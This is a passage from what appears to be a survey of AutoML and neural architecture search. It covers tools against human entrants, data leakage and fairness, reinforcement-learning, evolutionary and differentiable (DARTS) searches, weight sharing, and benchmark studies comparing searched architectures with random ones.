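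Comparisons with people are harder to interpret. In two contests on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, AutoGluon beat 99% of the human entrants after four hours of training. *Can AutoML outperform humans?* (Hanussek, Blohm and Kintz, 2020) compared four tools with the best results people had posted for 12 public datasets, and the tools equalled or beat those results on seven. But Kaggle's rankings include test runs and half-hearted attempts, and a significant share of entries don't beat a simple baseline. Beating most entrants is therefore easier than it sounds, though beating 99% of them is still impressive. The comparison with entrants also leaves out the work of the organisers, who had already decided what to predict, collected the data and chosen the metric.

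### What users kept for themselves

Those decisions take up much of a data scientist's job, which helps explain how data scientists reacted to the tools. Wang, Weisz and colleagues at IBM interviewed 20 data scientists at a large technology company for *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science* (2019). The interviewees worried about the automation of their jobs and thought it inevitable, but most were optimistic about their own future. They expected to work alongside the tools and considered human expertise indispensable. Few had much experience with AutoML, so they mostly described what they expected rather than what they had seen in practice.

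In *Whither AutoML?* (2021), Xin, Wu and colleagues interviewed people who already used such tools, from hobbyists to industry researchers. The tools automated much of the model building, but users still did most of the work of preparing data and designing features that depended on knowledge of their field. They struggled to see how a tool reached its result and to adjust what it did. Xin and colleagues concluded that designers should aim for a partnership between user and tool instead of full automation. Users' needs also vary, since a beginner may want simplicity above all while a company may need to reproduce each result.

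In a 2021 survey of 307 practitioners that the AMLB benchmark cites, 69% had at least partly automated the choice of models and settings. Deploying the resulting model takes more trust than trying it. In *Trust in AutoML* (2020), Jaimie Drozdal and colleagues, including researchers at IBM, studied what that trust depends on, counting willingness to deploy a model as trust. They interviewed data scientists, ran a controlled experiment, and asked participants to sort cards describing information a tool could provide. Participants trusted tools more when they could see more of how the tools worked, and they most valued performance scores and charts of the results.

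Checking a model's score can mislead people. Choosing the model with the best validation score inflates that score, and even a fresh test set doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. A more transparent tool could then make people trust a bad model more.

### Leaked answers and unfair models

A score can mislead because of leakage, where the data contains information that won't be available when the model is in use. Suppose a hospital wants to predict on admission which patients have pneumonia, and its records include the antibiotics each patient later received, which nearly reveal the diagnosis. A search will favour any pipeline that uses the antibiotics column, and because the column is in the training, validation and test data, the pipeline will score very well on all three. Those scores overstate how well it will work on new patients, because the column is still empty when they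 are admitted.

A program that generates hundreds of features is more likely to cause leakage than someone who chooses them by hand and may notice the problem. In the shop example, a model that predicts purchases in March must not count orders placed in March, so someone has to give the program a cutoff date. The usual remedies also depend on people asking when each column was filled in, looking at which features matter most, and treating a surprisingly good score as a warning. Gijsbers and colleagues removed datasets with known leakage from their benchmark. This made the comparison fairer, but users can't learn from its results how well the tools would work on data that nobody had checked.

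Fairness is harder because the problem often can't be solved by cleaning the data. A search for the lowest error may pick a model that makes far more mistakes about one group than another, especially if the first group is small. Researchers responded by adding a fairness metric as a second goal, much as TPOT added simplicity. Hilde Weerts and colleagues reviewed this approach in *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023) and disputed the assumption that optimising one more metric makes outcomes fair.

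For example, a bank might have 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, with 60 in the first group and 40 in the second who would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people, so the approval rates are unequal. If the bank requires equal rates, it could approve 60, 50 or 40 people from each group. If it chooses the most reliable applicants first, each option makes 20 mistakes among the 200 applicants, so all three score the same in a search that measures only accuracy and equal approval. Yet the first option lends to 20 people who will default, which may harm them as well as the bank, and the last refuses 20 people who would have repaid. In practice the bank also doesn't know which of the people it refused in the past would have repaid, and no search over models can supply that information.

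Weerts and colleagues conclude that fairness can't be automated, but still see a use for the software. It lets people who know the field specify what they want without knowing which algorithm achieves it. A method for making one model fairer may not suit the next problem, whereas a search can run again on the new data. It can also produce a range of models with different balances between accuracy and a chosen measure of fairness, showing how much of one each model gives up for the other. People then have to decide which groups to compare, which harms count and which balance to accept, or whether to use a model for that decision at all.

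## Searching for network architectures, 2016 to 2020

Auto-WEKA and its successors chose among existing algorithms, and tuning programs adjusted the settings of networks whose layout a person had designed. Searching for the layout itself is harder because each candidate is a graph, with any number of layers connected in many ways, rather than a fixed list of settings.

Researchers had tried to evolve such graphs long before deep learning. In 1989, Geoffrey Miller, Peter Todd and Shailesh Hegde encoded small networks as strings of bits that specified which units could connect. They trained each network by backpropagation and bred new strings from those whose networks had the lowest error. NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, evolves the weights as well as the connections. It starts with networks that have no hidden units, adds units and connections at random,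 and at first lets a new design compete mainly with similar ones, so that it has time to improve. This approach, called neuroevolution, worked for small networks. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) notes that evolved image classifiers had until then been less accurate than those people designed.

### A controller that learns from rewards

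Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller is a recurrent network, which produces a sequence one item at a time and takes each item as input for the next. For each layer of the new design, the controller gives probabilities for filter heights of 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels, and the program uses these to pick a height at random. It picks the filter's width and the number of filters the same way. The controller also gives a probability that each earlier layer feeds directly into the current one, so designs can include shortcuts similar to ResNet's.

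The program then builds the network and trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The reward is the cube of the network's best accuracy on 5,000 validation images during the last five passes. Cubing widens the gaps between good networks. For example, accuracies of 0.90 and 0.92 become rewards of 0.729 and 0.779.

As with other hyperparameters, no formula links these choices to the score, so backpropagation can't carry the reward back to the controller. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, gets around this. The method Zoph and Le used, called policy gradient, needs only the rewards and the probabilities that the controller gave to its own decisions:

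$$\nabla_{\theta} J \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_{\theta} \log P\big(a_t^{(k)} \mid a_1^{(k)}, \dots, a_{t-1}^{(k)};\, \theta\big)\,(R_k - b)$$

Here J is the expected reward, θ is the controller's parameters, m is the number of architectures in a batch, and T is the number of decisions in each. The decision at step t is a_t, R_k is the reward of architecture k, and the baseline b is a running average of earlier results. Each update moves θ in the direction of this sum, which makes decisions more likely if they led to above-average rewards and less likely otherwise.

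Suppose the baseline is 0.75 and the controller gives each of four filter widths a probability of 25%. A network with a width of 5 in its first layer gets a reward of 0.779, which is 0.029 above the baseline. The update raises that width's score in proportion to 0.75 × 0.029, or about 0.022, and lowers each of the other three in proportion to 0.25 × 0.029, or about 0.007. The update uses the same 0.029 for every other decision in the network, including any that lowered its accuracy. Only averaging over many networks can separate the good decisions from the bad, which is one reason the method needs so many trials.

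Zoph and Le trained 12,800 architectures, running 800 at once on 800 GPUs. The best design had 39 layers and a test error of 4.47%, compared with 3.74% and 3.46% for hand-designed networks of the DenseNet family. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer themselves, which raised the parameter count from 7.1 million to 37.4 million and reduced the error to 3.65%. They had also fixed the positions of the two pooling layers and grouped the layers in threes to shrink the search space. A search starting from random designs could therefore come close to the best human ones, but people made the final improvement.

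### Small cells for large images

The search took 28 days and used 22,400 GPU-days of computation, on images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Repeating it on ImageNet would have taken far too much computation. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) instead searched for a small building block, or cell, on CIFAR-10 and stacked copies of it to build an ImageNet network. The copies have the same architecture, but each learns its own weights. The idea came from hand-designed networks such as GoogLeNet and ResNet, which also repeat a module.

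The search designs two cells. A normal cell keeps the size of the feature maps, and a reduction cell halves their height and width. Each cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it and consists of five blocks. For each block, the controller makes five decisions:

1. which existing feature maps to use as the first input;
2. which to use as the second;
3. which of 13 operations to apply to the first;
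4. which to apply to the second;
5. whether to add the two results or stack them.

Each block's result becomes a possible input for later blocks, and the cell's output is a stack of the results that no later block used. Designing two cells of five blocks each takes 50 decisions, regardless of the final network's depth or the size of its images.

The search took four days on 500 GPUs, or 2,000 GPU-days. That was about an eleventh of the earlier figure, though the GPUs were also newer and faster. The best cells, called NASNet-A, produced a network that classified 82.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly with its first guess. This was 1.2 points above the best published hand-designed network, and the new network used 28% less computation per image. The result is stronger evidence than the CIFAR-10 result because the search never used ImageNet, so it could not have fitted the cells to chance details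 of that dataset.

NASNet-A was only slightly better than the best hand-designed network on CIFAR-10. A large version had an error of 2.40%, against 2.56% for the hand-designed network. Both were trained with cutout, a human-designed technique that blanks out a random square of each training image. In a smaller NASNet-A, cutout alone reduced the error from 3.41% to 2.65%, a reduction nearly five times as large as the difference between the two networks.

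### Removing the oldest candidate

Real and colleagues searched almost the same space by evolution. They started with 100 random pairs of cells and trained a small network for each. In each cycle, the program drew 25 networks at random from the population, copied the architecture of the most accurate one, and usually made one random change to the copy, either to an operation or to the source of an input. It then trained the new network for 25 passes through the training data, added it to the population, and removed the oldest network.

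The standard method removes the worst network in the sample instead. That lets a network with a lucky score stay in the population indefinitely and produce many descendants. When the program removes the oldest, every network disappears after 100 new ones have arrived, however well it scored. Its architecture can survive only through descendants, which train from scratch and get new scores, so it lasts only if it trains well repeatedly. Real and colleagues called this method regularised evolution. In small experiments, it usually beat the standard method. It also did better in an artificial search space where noisy scores were the only difficulty, which supports their explanation.

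Real and colleagues compared evolution with NASNet's reinforcement learning controller, using the same training code, five runs of each, and 20,000 networks per run. Evolution was ahead early on. By the end both methods had reached similar accuracy, but the evolved networks needed less computation per image. Each run took about seven days on 450 GPUs, or 3,150 GPU-days. The network built from the best evolved cells, AmoebaNet-A, reached 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet at about the size of the large NASNet-A. Enlarged to 469 million parameters, it reached 83.9%, a record at the time. The evolutionary program was much simpler than the reinforcement learning one, but most research groups couldn't afford to run either.

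### Sharing weights between candidates

These searches trained thousands of networks, recorded one score for each, and threw the weights away. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, a method that reuses the weights. ENAS builds one large network that contains every candidate. Each operation at each position has its own set of weights, shared by all candidates that use that operation there.

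In one of their search spaces, each of a network's 12 layers uses one of six operations. That allows 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, combinations of operations, and the choice of shortcuts raises the number of possible networks to 1.6 × 10²⁹. The large network covers all of them with only 12 × 6 = 72 operations.

ENAS alternates between two phases. In the first, it holds the controller fixed and makes one pass through the training images. For each batch, it draws a candidate from the controller and updates only the shared weights that the candidate uses. In the second phase, it holds the shared weights fixed and trains the controller by policy gradient, with the candidate's accuracy on a batch of validation images as the reward. Estimating a candidate's performance takes a fraction of a second instead of hours of training. At the end, ENAS draws several candidates, keeps the one with the best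 score on a single validation batch, and trains it from scratch.

The search for cells took 11.5 hours on one GPU, less than a thousandth of the GPU time used to find NASNet-A. The resulting network had a test error of 3.54% on CIFAR-10, close to NASNet-A's 3.41%.

Sharing weights is a compromise, however, because the same filter may follow a convolution in one candidate and pooling in another, and it has to work with both. Pham and colleagues were encouraged by evidence, including results from Razavian and colleagues, that weights learned for one task often work for others. But *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that sharing prevents any single architecture from reaching its best performance during the search, and that the procedure is not guaranteed to settle on a good answer. If sharing hurts some candidates more than others, the search will rank them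 wrongly.

### DARTS

*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) removed the controller. It also trains one large network, but it runs all the candidate operations at once and mixes their outputs. Because the mixing proportions can change smoothly, gradient descent can adjust the architecture just as it adjusts the weights.

A DARTS cell has two inputs and four intermediate nodes, each holding a set of feature maps. An edge connects every node to each later one, which makes 14 edges. Every edge offers eight operations. One of them is a skip connection, which passes the input on unchanged, and another outputs only zeros, which amounts to having no edge. For edge (i, j), each operation o in the list 𝒪 has a score α, and the edge outputs

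$$\bar{o}^{(i,j)}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} p_o\, o(x), \qquad p_o = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\big)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp\big(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)}\big)}$$

This formula, called a softmax, makes the proportions p positive numbers that add up to 1. All the scores start at zero, so the operations start with equal shares.

Consider an edge with three operations whose outputs at one position are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. With equal shares, the edge outputs 0.6. If δ is the amount by which the validation loss changes per unit of the edge's output, the slope for each score is

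$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial \alpha_o} = \delta\, p_o\, \big(o(x) - \bar{o}(x)\big)$$

Suppose δ is −1, so that a larger output would reduce the loss. The slope is then −0.1 for the convolution, 0 for pooling and +0.1 for the skip connection. A step of size 1 changes the scores to 0.1, 0 and −0.1. For the last row of the table, suppose the scores have reached 1.2, 0.3 and 0.6 by the end of the search.

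| | Convolution | Max-pooling | Skip connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at one position | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Share at the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Share after one step | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.301 |
| Share at the end | 0.511 | 0.208 | 0.281 |

DARTS then keeps the convolution, which has the largest share, and deletes the other two. In the full method, each node keeps its two strongest incoming edges, each with its strongest operation other than zero, so 8 of the 14 edges remain. This can change the network a great deal. In the example, the edge's output jumps from 0.67 to 0.9, although the later layers were trained with 0.67.

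The scores are hyperparameters, so they belong to the outer loop, which lowers the validation loss, while the inner loop trains the weights w on the training loss. Finishing the inner training after every change to α would take far too long. DARTS instead alternates between one step for α and one step for w. To calculate the slope for α, it replaces the fully trained weights, w*(α), with the result of a single trial step of size ξ:

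$$\nabla_{\alpha} L_{\text{val}}\big(w^{*}(\alpha), \alpha\big) \approx \nabla_{\alpha} L_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi \nabla_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha),\, \alpha\big)$$

Setting ξ to zero is faster, but it leaves out how the weights will adapt to the new architecture. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with one weight and one score, where the training loss is (w − α)² and the validation loss is αw − 2α + 1. Full training always leads to w = α, which makes the validation loss (α − 1)², so the best α is 1. If the search starts from α = 2 and w = −2, then with ξ = 0 the slope is w − 2 = −4, so the program raises α, away from the best value. With ξ = 0.5, the trial step moves w to 2, the slope is +2, and the program lowers α. If the steps are small, the version with ξ = 0 eventually settles at α = 2, where the validation loss is 1 instead of 0.

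Liu and colleagues also tried fitting α and w together on all the data, without a separate validation set. The resulting cells had errors of 3.56% and 4.16%, depending on how the updates were arranged, compared with 2.76% for the two-level method. Franceschi and colleagues described the same failure for tuning on the training loss.

To compare the methods, Liu and colleagues retrained the NASNet-A and AmoebaNet-A cells with their own settings and reran the published ENAS code eight times. All the networks used cutout.

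| Cells | Search cost (GPU-days) | Test error on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 2.83 |
| AmoebaNet-A | 3,150 | 3.12 |
| ENAS, best of eight searches | 4 | 2.91 |
| DARTS with ξ = 0, best of four searches | 1.5 | 3.00 |
| DARTS with ξ > 0, best of four searches | 4 | 2.76 |

The GPU-days listed for DARTS leave out one for choosing among the four cells and 1.5 for the final training. The errors are too close to show that DARTS finds better cells than NASNet's controller, since training the same DARTS cell repeatedly gave a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points. On ImageNet, the DARTS cell had an error of 26.7%, slightly worse than NASNet-A's 26.0%. But the saving in computation is far too large for differences between GPUs to explain. Even random cells from the same space reached an error of 3.29% on CIFAR-10, which raised the question of how much any of these searches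 contributed.

Running every operation at once takes a lot of memory, so Liu and colleagues searched with a stack of 8 narrow cells and then built the final network from 20 wider ones. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) notes that most methods of this type still search only for a cell, to keep the problem manageable.

### Too many skip connections

Other researchers soon found that DARTS often produced poor networks. Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, ran it on simplified versions of its search space, which should have been easier to search. In one version, DARTS could choose only a convolution or a skip connection for each edge, and it chose skip connections almost everywhere. In another, they replaced the skip connection with an operation that outputs noise, and DARTS chose the noise for five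 of the eight places in the cell.

They also built a space with only 81 architectures and trained all of them to find the best one. DARTS got close to it, but after about 40 passes through the data it began choosing worse architectures. The decline could not be detected from the large network's validation error, which kept falling.

In *Fair DARTS*, Chu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) argue that DARTS prefers skip connections because they make the large network easier to train during the search. On a mixed edge, a skip connection runs alongside a convolution, and together they form a block much like ResNet's. This training benefit raises the skip connection's score, and because the shares must add up to 1, the convolution's share falls. The final step then keeps the skip connection and deletes the convolution that made it useful. When Chu and colleagues ran DARTS directly on ImageNet, it chose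 a skip connection in 11 of 19 layers, which effectively removed those layers, and the resulting network was only 66.4% accurate.

Their remedy gives each operation an independent weight between 0 and 1, so one operation can gain weight without another losing it. An extra term in the loss pushes these weights towards 0 or 1, which makes the final deletion less disruptive. The same ImageNet search then removed only one layer and reached 75.6%. *DARTS-* (2020) gives a similar diagnosis, that the skip connection both helps training and is a candidate for the final network. It adds a separate skip connection to help with training and fades it out during the search, so the candidate no longer gets credit for that help.

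Zela and colleagues studied the step that deletes all but one operation from each mixture. Near a minimum of the validation loss, moving the scores a distance d in the steepest direction raises the loss by about λd²/2, where λ measures how sharply the loss curves. This deletion is a large move, so it raises the loss more when λ is large. Across 24 architectures from one search space, λ had a correlation of 0.87 with the final test error. The researchers therefore stopped the search when λ began to rise quickly, which reduced the average error in that space from 4.66% to 3.05%.

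Stronger regularisation of the weights during the search also helped. Zela and colleagues recommended running four searches with different regularisation strengths and keeping the best result. This lowered the error in all four of their simplified search spaces on CIFAR-10, in one case from 7.20% to 3.56%. In the original search space, it cut the error on CIFAR-100 from 20.6% to 18.0% but made no difference on the similar CIFAR-10, the dataset on which Liu and colleagues had developed DARTS. The original settings had worked on CIFAR-10 partly because people had tuned them for that dataset.

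*DARTS+* (2019) reports that changing the learning rate or penalising skip connections only delays the collapse, and recommends stopping the search early. One of its stopping rules, as Chu and colleagues describe it, allows at most two skip connections per cell. This rule works, but it puts a human judgement about good architectures back into the search.

*Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (2021) changed only how the final architecture is chosen after a DARTS search. It argues that an operation's share doesn't measure how much the operation contributes. Its method removes each operation from the trained network in turn and keeps the one whose removal hurts performance most. This consistently produced better architectures from large networks trained in the same way, so at least part of the failure came from how DARTS made the final choice.

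### Speed on a phone

Accuracy isn't the only thing that matters in a network for a phone. Designers often estimated speed by counting multiplications, but the count can mislead. A small NASNet-A and the hand-designed MobileNet need about the same number, 564 and 575 million, yet on a Pixel phone NASNet-A took 183 milliseconds per image and MobileNet 113. *MnasNet* (2018) describes a search that ran every candidate on real phones and combined its accuracy and its measured time in the reward:

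$$\text{reward}(m) = \text{ACC}(m) \times \left[\frac{\text{LAT}(m)}{T}\right]^{-0.07}$$

LAT is the time per image, and T is the target time, here 75 milliseconds. The exponent is based on the observation that doubling a network's time usually raises its accuracy by about 5% in relative terms. Since 1.05 × 2^(−0.07) is almost exactly 1, a change of that kind leaves the reward almost unchanged. The search therefore favours networks that are more accurate than this usual trade-off would predict for their speed.

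| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Time per image (ms) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, designed by hand | 72.0 | 75 | 0.720 |
| NASNet-A, small version | 74.0 | 183 | 0.695 |
| MnasNet-A1 | 75.2 | 78 | 0.750 |

Repeating one cell throughout a network is wasteful on a phone, because early layers handle much larger feature maps than later ones. The search therefore divided the network into blocks and separately chose a layer design to repeat within each block. The controller tried about 8,000 networks, each trained for five passes through ImageNet. The whole search took 4.5 days on 64 of Google's TPU chips.

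People still determined much of the result. The options for each block stayed close to MobileNetV2, with at most one layer more or fewer and 75%, 100% or 125% of the original number of filters. The options also included squeeze-and-excitation, a human-designed component that rescales each feature map according to the whole image. Without it, the search found a network with 74.5% accuracy at 77 milliseconds. About 0.7 of the 3.2 points gained over MobileNetV2 therefore depended on that component, and most of the rest can be credited to the search.

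### Search and scaling in EfficientNet

EfficientNet is often cited as a success of architecture search, but the search designed only the smallest of its eight networks. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, used MnasNet's search space and a similar reward, with the number of operations in place of time on a phone. This gave EfficientNet-B0, with 5.3 million parameters and 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet. The larger networks, B1 to B7, came from a rule that Tan and Le devised for enlarging B0:

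$$\text{depth} = \alpha^{\phi}, \quad \text{width} = \beta^{\phi}, \quad \text{resolution} = \gamma^{\phi}, \qquad \alpha\,\beta^2\gamma^2 \approx 2$$

Each quantity is a multiple of its value in B0. Width is the number of filters per layer, and resolution is the height and width of the input image. Doubling the depth doubles the computation, while doubling the width or the resolution quadruples it, which is why β and γ are squared. Raising φ by 1 therefore roughly doubles the computation. A person picks φ according to the available computing power.

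Tan and Le found the three constants with a small grid search around B0, which gave 1.2 for depth, 1.1 for width and 1.15 for resolution. They used the same constants for every size because repeating the search on large networks would have taken too much compute. They judged that the three should grow together, since a larger image needs more layers to cover it and more filters to capture its finer patterns.

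They tested the rule separately from the search by enlarging B0 and the hand-designed ResNet-50 in different ways, each requiring about four times the original computation. The figures are percentage accuracies on ImageNet.

| What they enlarged | EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.3 | 76.0 |
| Depth only | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Width only | 78.9 | 77.7 |
| Resolution only | 79.1 | 77.5 |
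| All three | 81.1 | 78.8 |

The rule beat the best single change by 2.0 points for B0 and by 0.7 for ResNet-50, so it works without a searched network, though it helped B0 more. B7, the largest network, reached 84.3% accuracy with 66 million parameters, matching an enlarged AmoebaNet that had 557 million.

Tan and Le's experiments don't separate the effect of the search from that of the newer training methods they also used. B0 was more accurate than ResNet-50 with about a tenth of the computation, but they credit the gains to architecture, scaling and training together.

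### Operations, layouts and diagrams

In all these searches, people wrote the list of operations. Zoph and colleagues chose their 13 because they were common in published networks. A search could combine the listed operations in new ways but could not add new ones. People also chose how many cells to stack, how many filters to start with, and when to double that number. Language models began to write search spaces only later.

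The architectures found by search were easier to examine than their weights. A cell fits in a small diagram, and researchers could change part of an architecture and retrain the network to measure the effect. Zoph and Le tested a 15-layer network from their search, which had an error of 5.50%. Removing all its shortcuts raised the error to 7.97%, but connecting every layer to every later one raised it only to 5.56%. The network needed shortcuts, but it worked almost as well without the particular pattern the search had found.

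Real and colleagues looked for patterns across whole populations of evolved cells. These cells had far more branches leading straight to the output than random cells did. When the team trained networks with different numbers of these branches, those with more were more accurate. The team then manually extended the trends they saw in the evolved designs and adjusted the resulting network for fast training. This network, AmoebaNet-D, won a Stanford competition for the lowest cost of training on ImageNet.

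## What controlled comparisons showed about architecture search, 2019 to 2022

A searched network's accuracy depends on the search space people designed and how they trained the final network, as well as on the search itself. To isolate the effect of the search, researchers need to compare the searched architectures with ones drawn at random from the same space and trained in the same way. If the searched architectures are no more accurate, their accuracy is due to the space and the training. In the DARTS experiments, random cells came within about half a percentage point of the searched ones on CIFAR-10.

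### Random search as a control

Early comparisons with random search were weak. The ENAS paper trained a single random architecture, and the DARTS paper picked the best of 24. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) gave random search about as much computation as DARTS.

The first version of random search stopped weak candidates early by successive halving, keeping the best quarter in each round, which let it try more than 700 architectures in nine GPU-days. The second version trained shared weights as ENAS does, but chose architectures at random instead of using a controller. It then scored thousands of architectures with the shared weights and trained the best one from scratch.

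Li and Talwalkar also searched for language networks using Penn Treebank, a collection of text. They scored the networks by perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts the next word better.

| Method | Test error on CIFAR-10 (%) | Perplexity on Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline published with DARTS | 3.29 | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03 | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85 | 55.5 |
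| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78 | 55.9 |

The third row shows the first run of that method. Its error on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.92% over six runs, and a second run on Penn Treebank gave 56.5. Even so, the gap between DARTS and random search on CIFAR-10 shrank from 0.53 points to 0.14. On Penn Treebank, tuning the ordinary settings of a hand-designed network gave 56.3 without any architecture search.

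Random search also needed human tuning. Its shared-weight version averaged 3.45% error over four trials with the training settings from DARTS. Li and Talwalkar reduced this to 3.03% by adjusting settings such as the length of training and the width of the large network.

They also checked 12 recent conference papers on new search methods and found that none included enough to repeat its experiments exactly. Six lacked the search code, and the other six lacked the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices.

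In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Yu, Sciuto and colleagues used a simpler control, a single random architecture with no selection. They repeated each search and each random draw ten times. In the DARTS space, the random architectures averaged 96.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10. DARTS averaged 96.62%, ENAS 96.76%, and NAO, which searches with a learned predictor of accuracy, 96.86%. ENAS and NAO beat the random architectures by more than chance would easily explain, but by less than 0.4 points. On Penn Treebank, the random architectures did better on average than those from DARTS and NAO.

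### How much came from training

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the control to eight search methods and five image datasets. For each combination, they ran eight searches and drew eight random architectures from the same method's space, then trained all sixteen with that method's own procedure. Their measure was the relative improvement over the random architectures:

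$$RI = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{search}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}$$

Across the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched architectures improved on the random ones by an average of about 0.14%. In 13 combinations, they were worse. Only P-DARTS, a variant of DARTS, found better architectures than the random ones on all five datasets.

"NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard" (2020) trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10, using ten different training procedures. The plainest ran for 600 passes through the data with no special techniques. The most elaborate ran for 1,500 passes, added cutout and other image alterations, and used more filters per layer. The difference in accuracy was over 3 percentage points, whereas the best improvement from search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69. Training doesn't account for all of the 3 points,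 because adding filters also changes the network, but people, rather than a search algorithm, chose all of these changes. The best random architecture reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record at the time.

Search could gain little within the DARTS space because most of its architectures performed similarly. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from it, with accuracies from 96.18% to 97.56% and a mean of 97.03%. When they replaced the list of operations with a deliberately crude one, including filters of 11 by 11 pixels, the accuracies fell by only 0.18 points. Retraining an architecture with a different random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, enough to reorder much of the ranking. The people who designed the space had already ruled out most bad networks when they decided how to build a cell and stack the copies.

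These results apply to searches that use little compute. Yang and colleagues chose methods that took less than four GPU-days, and most of these methods shared weights between candidates. They did not test the searches behind NASNet and AmoebaNet, which trained thousands of candidates separately.

### Tables of trained networks

Those searches took so much computation that almost no one could repeat them many times. In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) got around this by training every network in a small search space and publishing the results as a table. Each cell in the space has an input, an output and up to five nodes between them, with at most nine connections. Each of these nodes uses one of three operations. There are 2²¹ × 3⁵, or about 510 million, ways to write down such a cell, but removing invalid cells and those that describe the same computation as another leaves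 423,624 different architectures.

Ying and colleagues trained each architecture on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four lengths, from 4 to 108 passes through the data. The roughly 5 million runs took over 100 years of computing time on Google's TPU chips. A search program can now look up a candidate's accuracy in these results in milliseconds, so anyone can simulate a long search on a laptop.

NAS-Bench-101 ran seven search methods 500 times each, looking up the accuracy of each network in a table of earlier training results. Training the networks afresh would have taken more than 900 TPU-years. Regularised evolution, SMAC and BOHB reached random search's final result about five times as fast and kept improving, while TPE did no better than random search. Hyperband's early stopping gave little of its usual speedup because the rankings after short and long training did not agree well. The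 best cell in the table had an accuracy of 94.32%, against 93.12% for a cell resembling ResNet's, and a randomly chosen cell had about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being one of the very best.

Guided search clearly beat random search here, though it had barely done so in the other studies. Much of the explanation lies in how the methods scored candidates. The table supplies accuracies from separate training, while DARTS and ENAS rely on shared weights. Yu and colleagues used the table to measure what sharing does to the ranking. They trained shared weights for the same cells and compared the two rankings by Kendall's τ:

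$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. In the full space τ averaged 0.195, so ranking with the shared weights ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. In a space of 32 small language networks, each trained ten times to find its true rank, τ was −0.004.

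This damaged the searches badly. Over ten runs with shared weights, the best cell that ENAS found ranked 96,939th. The chance that ten random picks would all rank lower is

$$\left(1 - \frac{96{,}939}{423{,}624}\right)^{10} \approx 0.07$$

so random picking would have won 93% of the time. When Yu and colleagues gave the ENAS controller the real accuracies from the table, its best cell ranked 4,610th and the chance of beating ten random picks rose to 90%. For NAO it rose from 62% to 92%.

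*Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) also found that rankings from shared weights were far from the true rankings and varied a lot between runs. One remedy is to use shared weights only to shortlist candidates. *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes a search that re-ranks its candidates independently before training the winner at full width.

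A learned controller can also beat random sampling outside such tables. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) compared 20 architectures from a trained controller with 20 random ones on labelling every pixel in an image. The controller's architectures were reliably better, and remained better after longer training.

### Ten tasks beyond ordinary photographs

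The tables let researchers run experiments with less computation and repeat them more easily, but they covered only small convolutional cells for classifying small images. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) provided results for 15,625 cells on several datasets. Unlike *NAS-Bench-101*, it could test methods that share weights, but its datasets also consisted of photographs. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* that such tables kept most later research in the same narrow setting. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) still used both benchmarks as test problems.

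A search that finds the best network in a benchmark may not produce a useful one. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary Wide ResNet, a hand-designed network with many filters per layer, beats all 15,625 networks in NAS-Bench-201. Tu, Khodak and colleagues (2021) pointed this out in *NAS-Bench-360* and proposed a wider test of ten tasks, from detecting heart disease to finding cosmic rays in telescope images. They compared a Wide ResNet with default settings, a version of DARTS with a better update rule, and networks that experts had designed for each task. The table shows results for six of the tasks, and lower scores are better.

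| Task | Wide ResNet | DARTS | Experts' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 100 categories (% error) | 23.4 | 24.0 | 19.4 |
| Photographs projected onto a sphere (% error) | 85.8 | 48.2 | 67.4 |
| Hand gestures from muscle signals (% error) | 6.8 | 17.7 | 8.7 |
| Land cover from satellite data (% error) | 15.5 | 12.5 | 19.8 |
| Sound events (1 − average precision) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Flow of a fluid (relative error) | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.008 |

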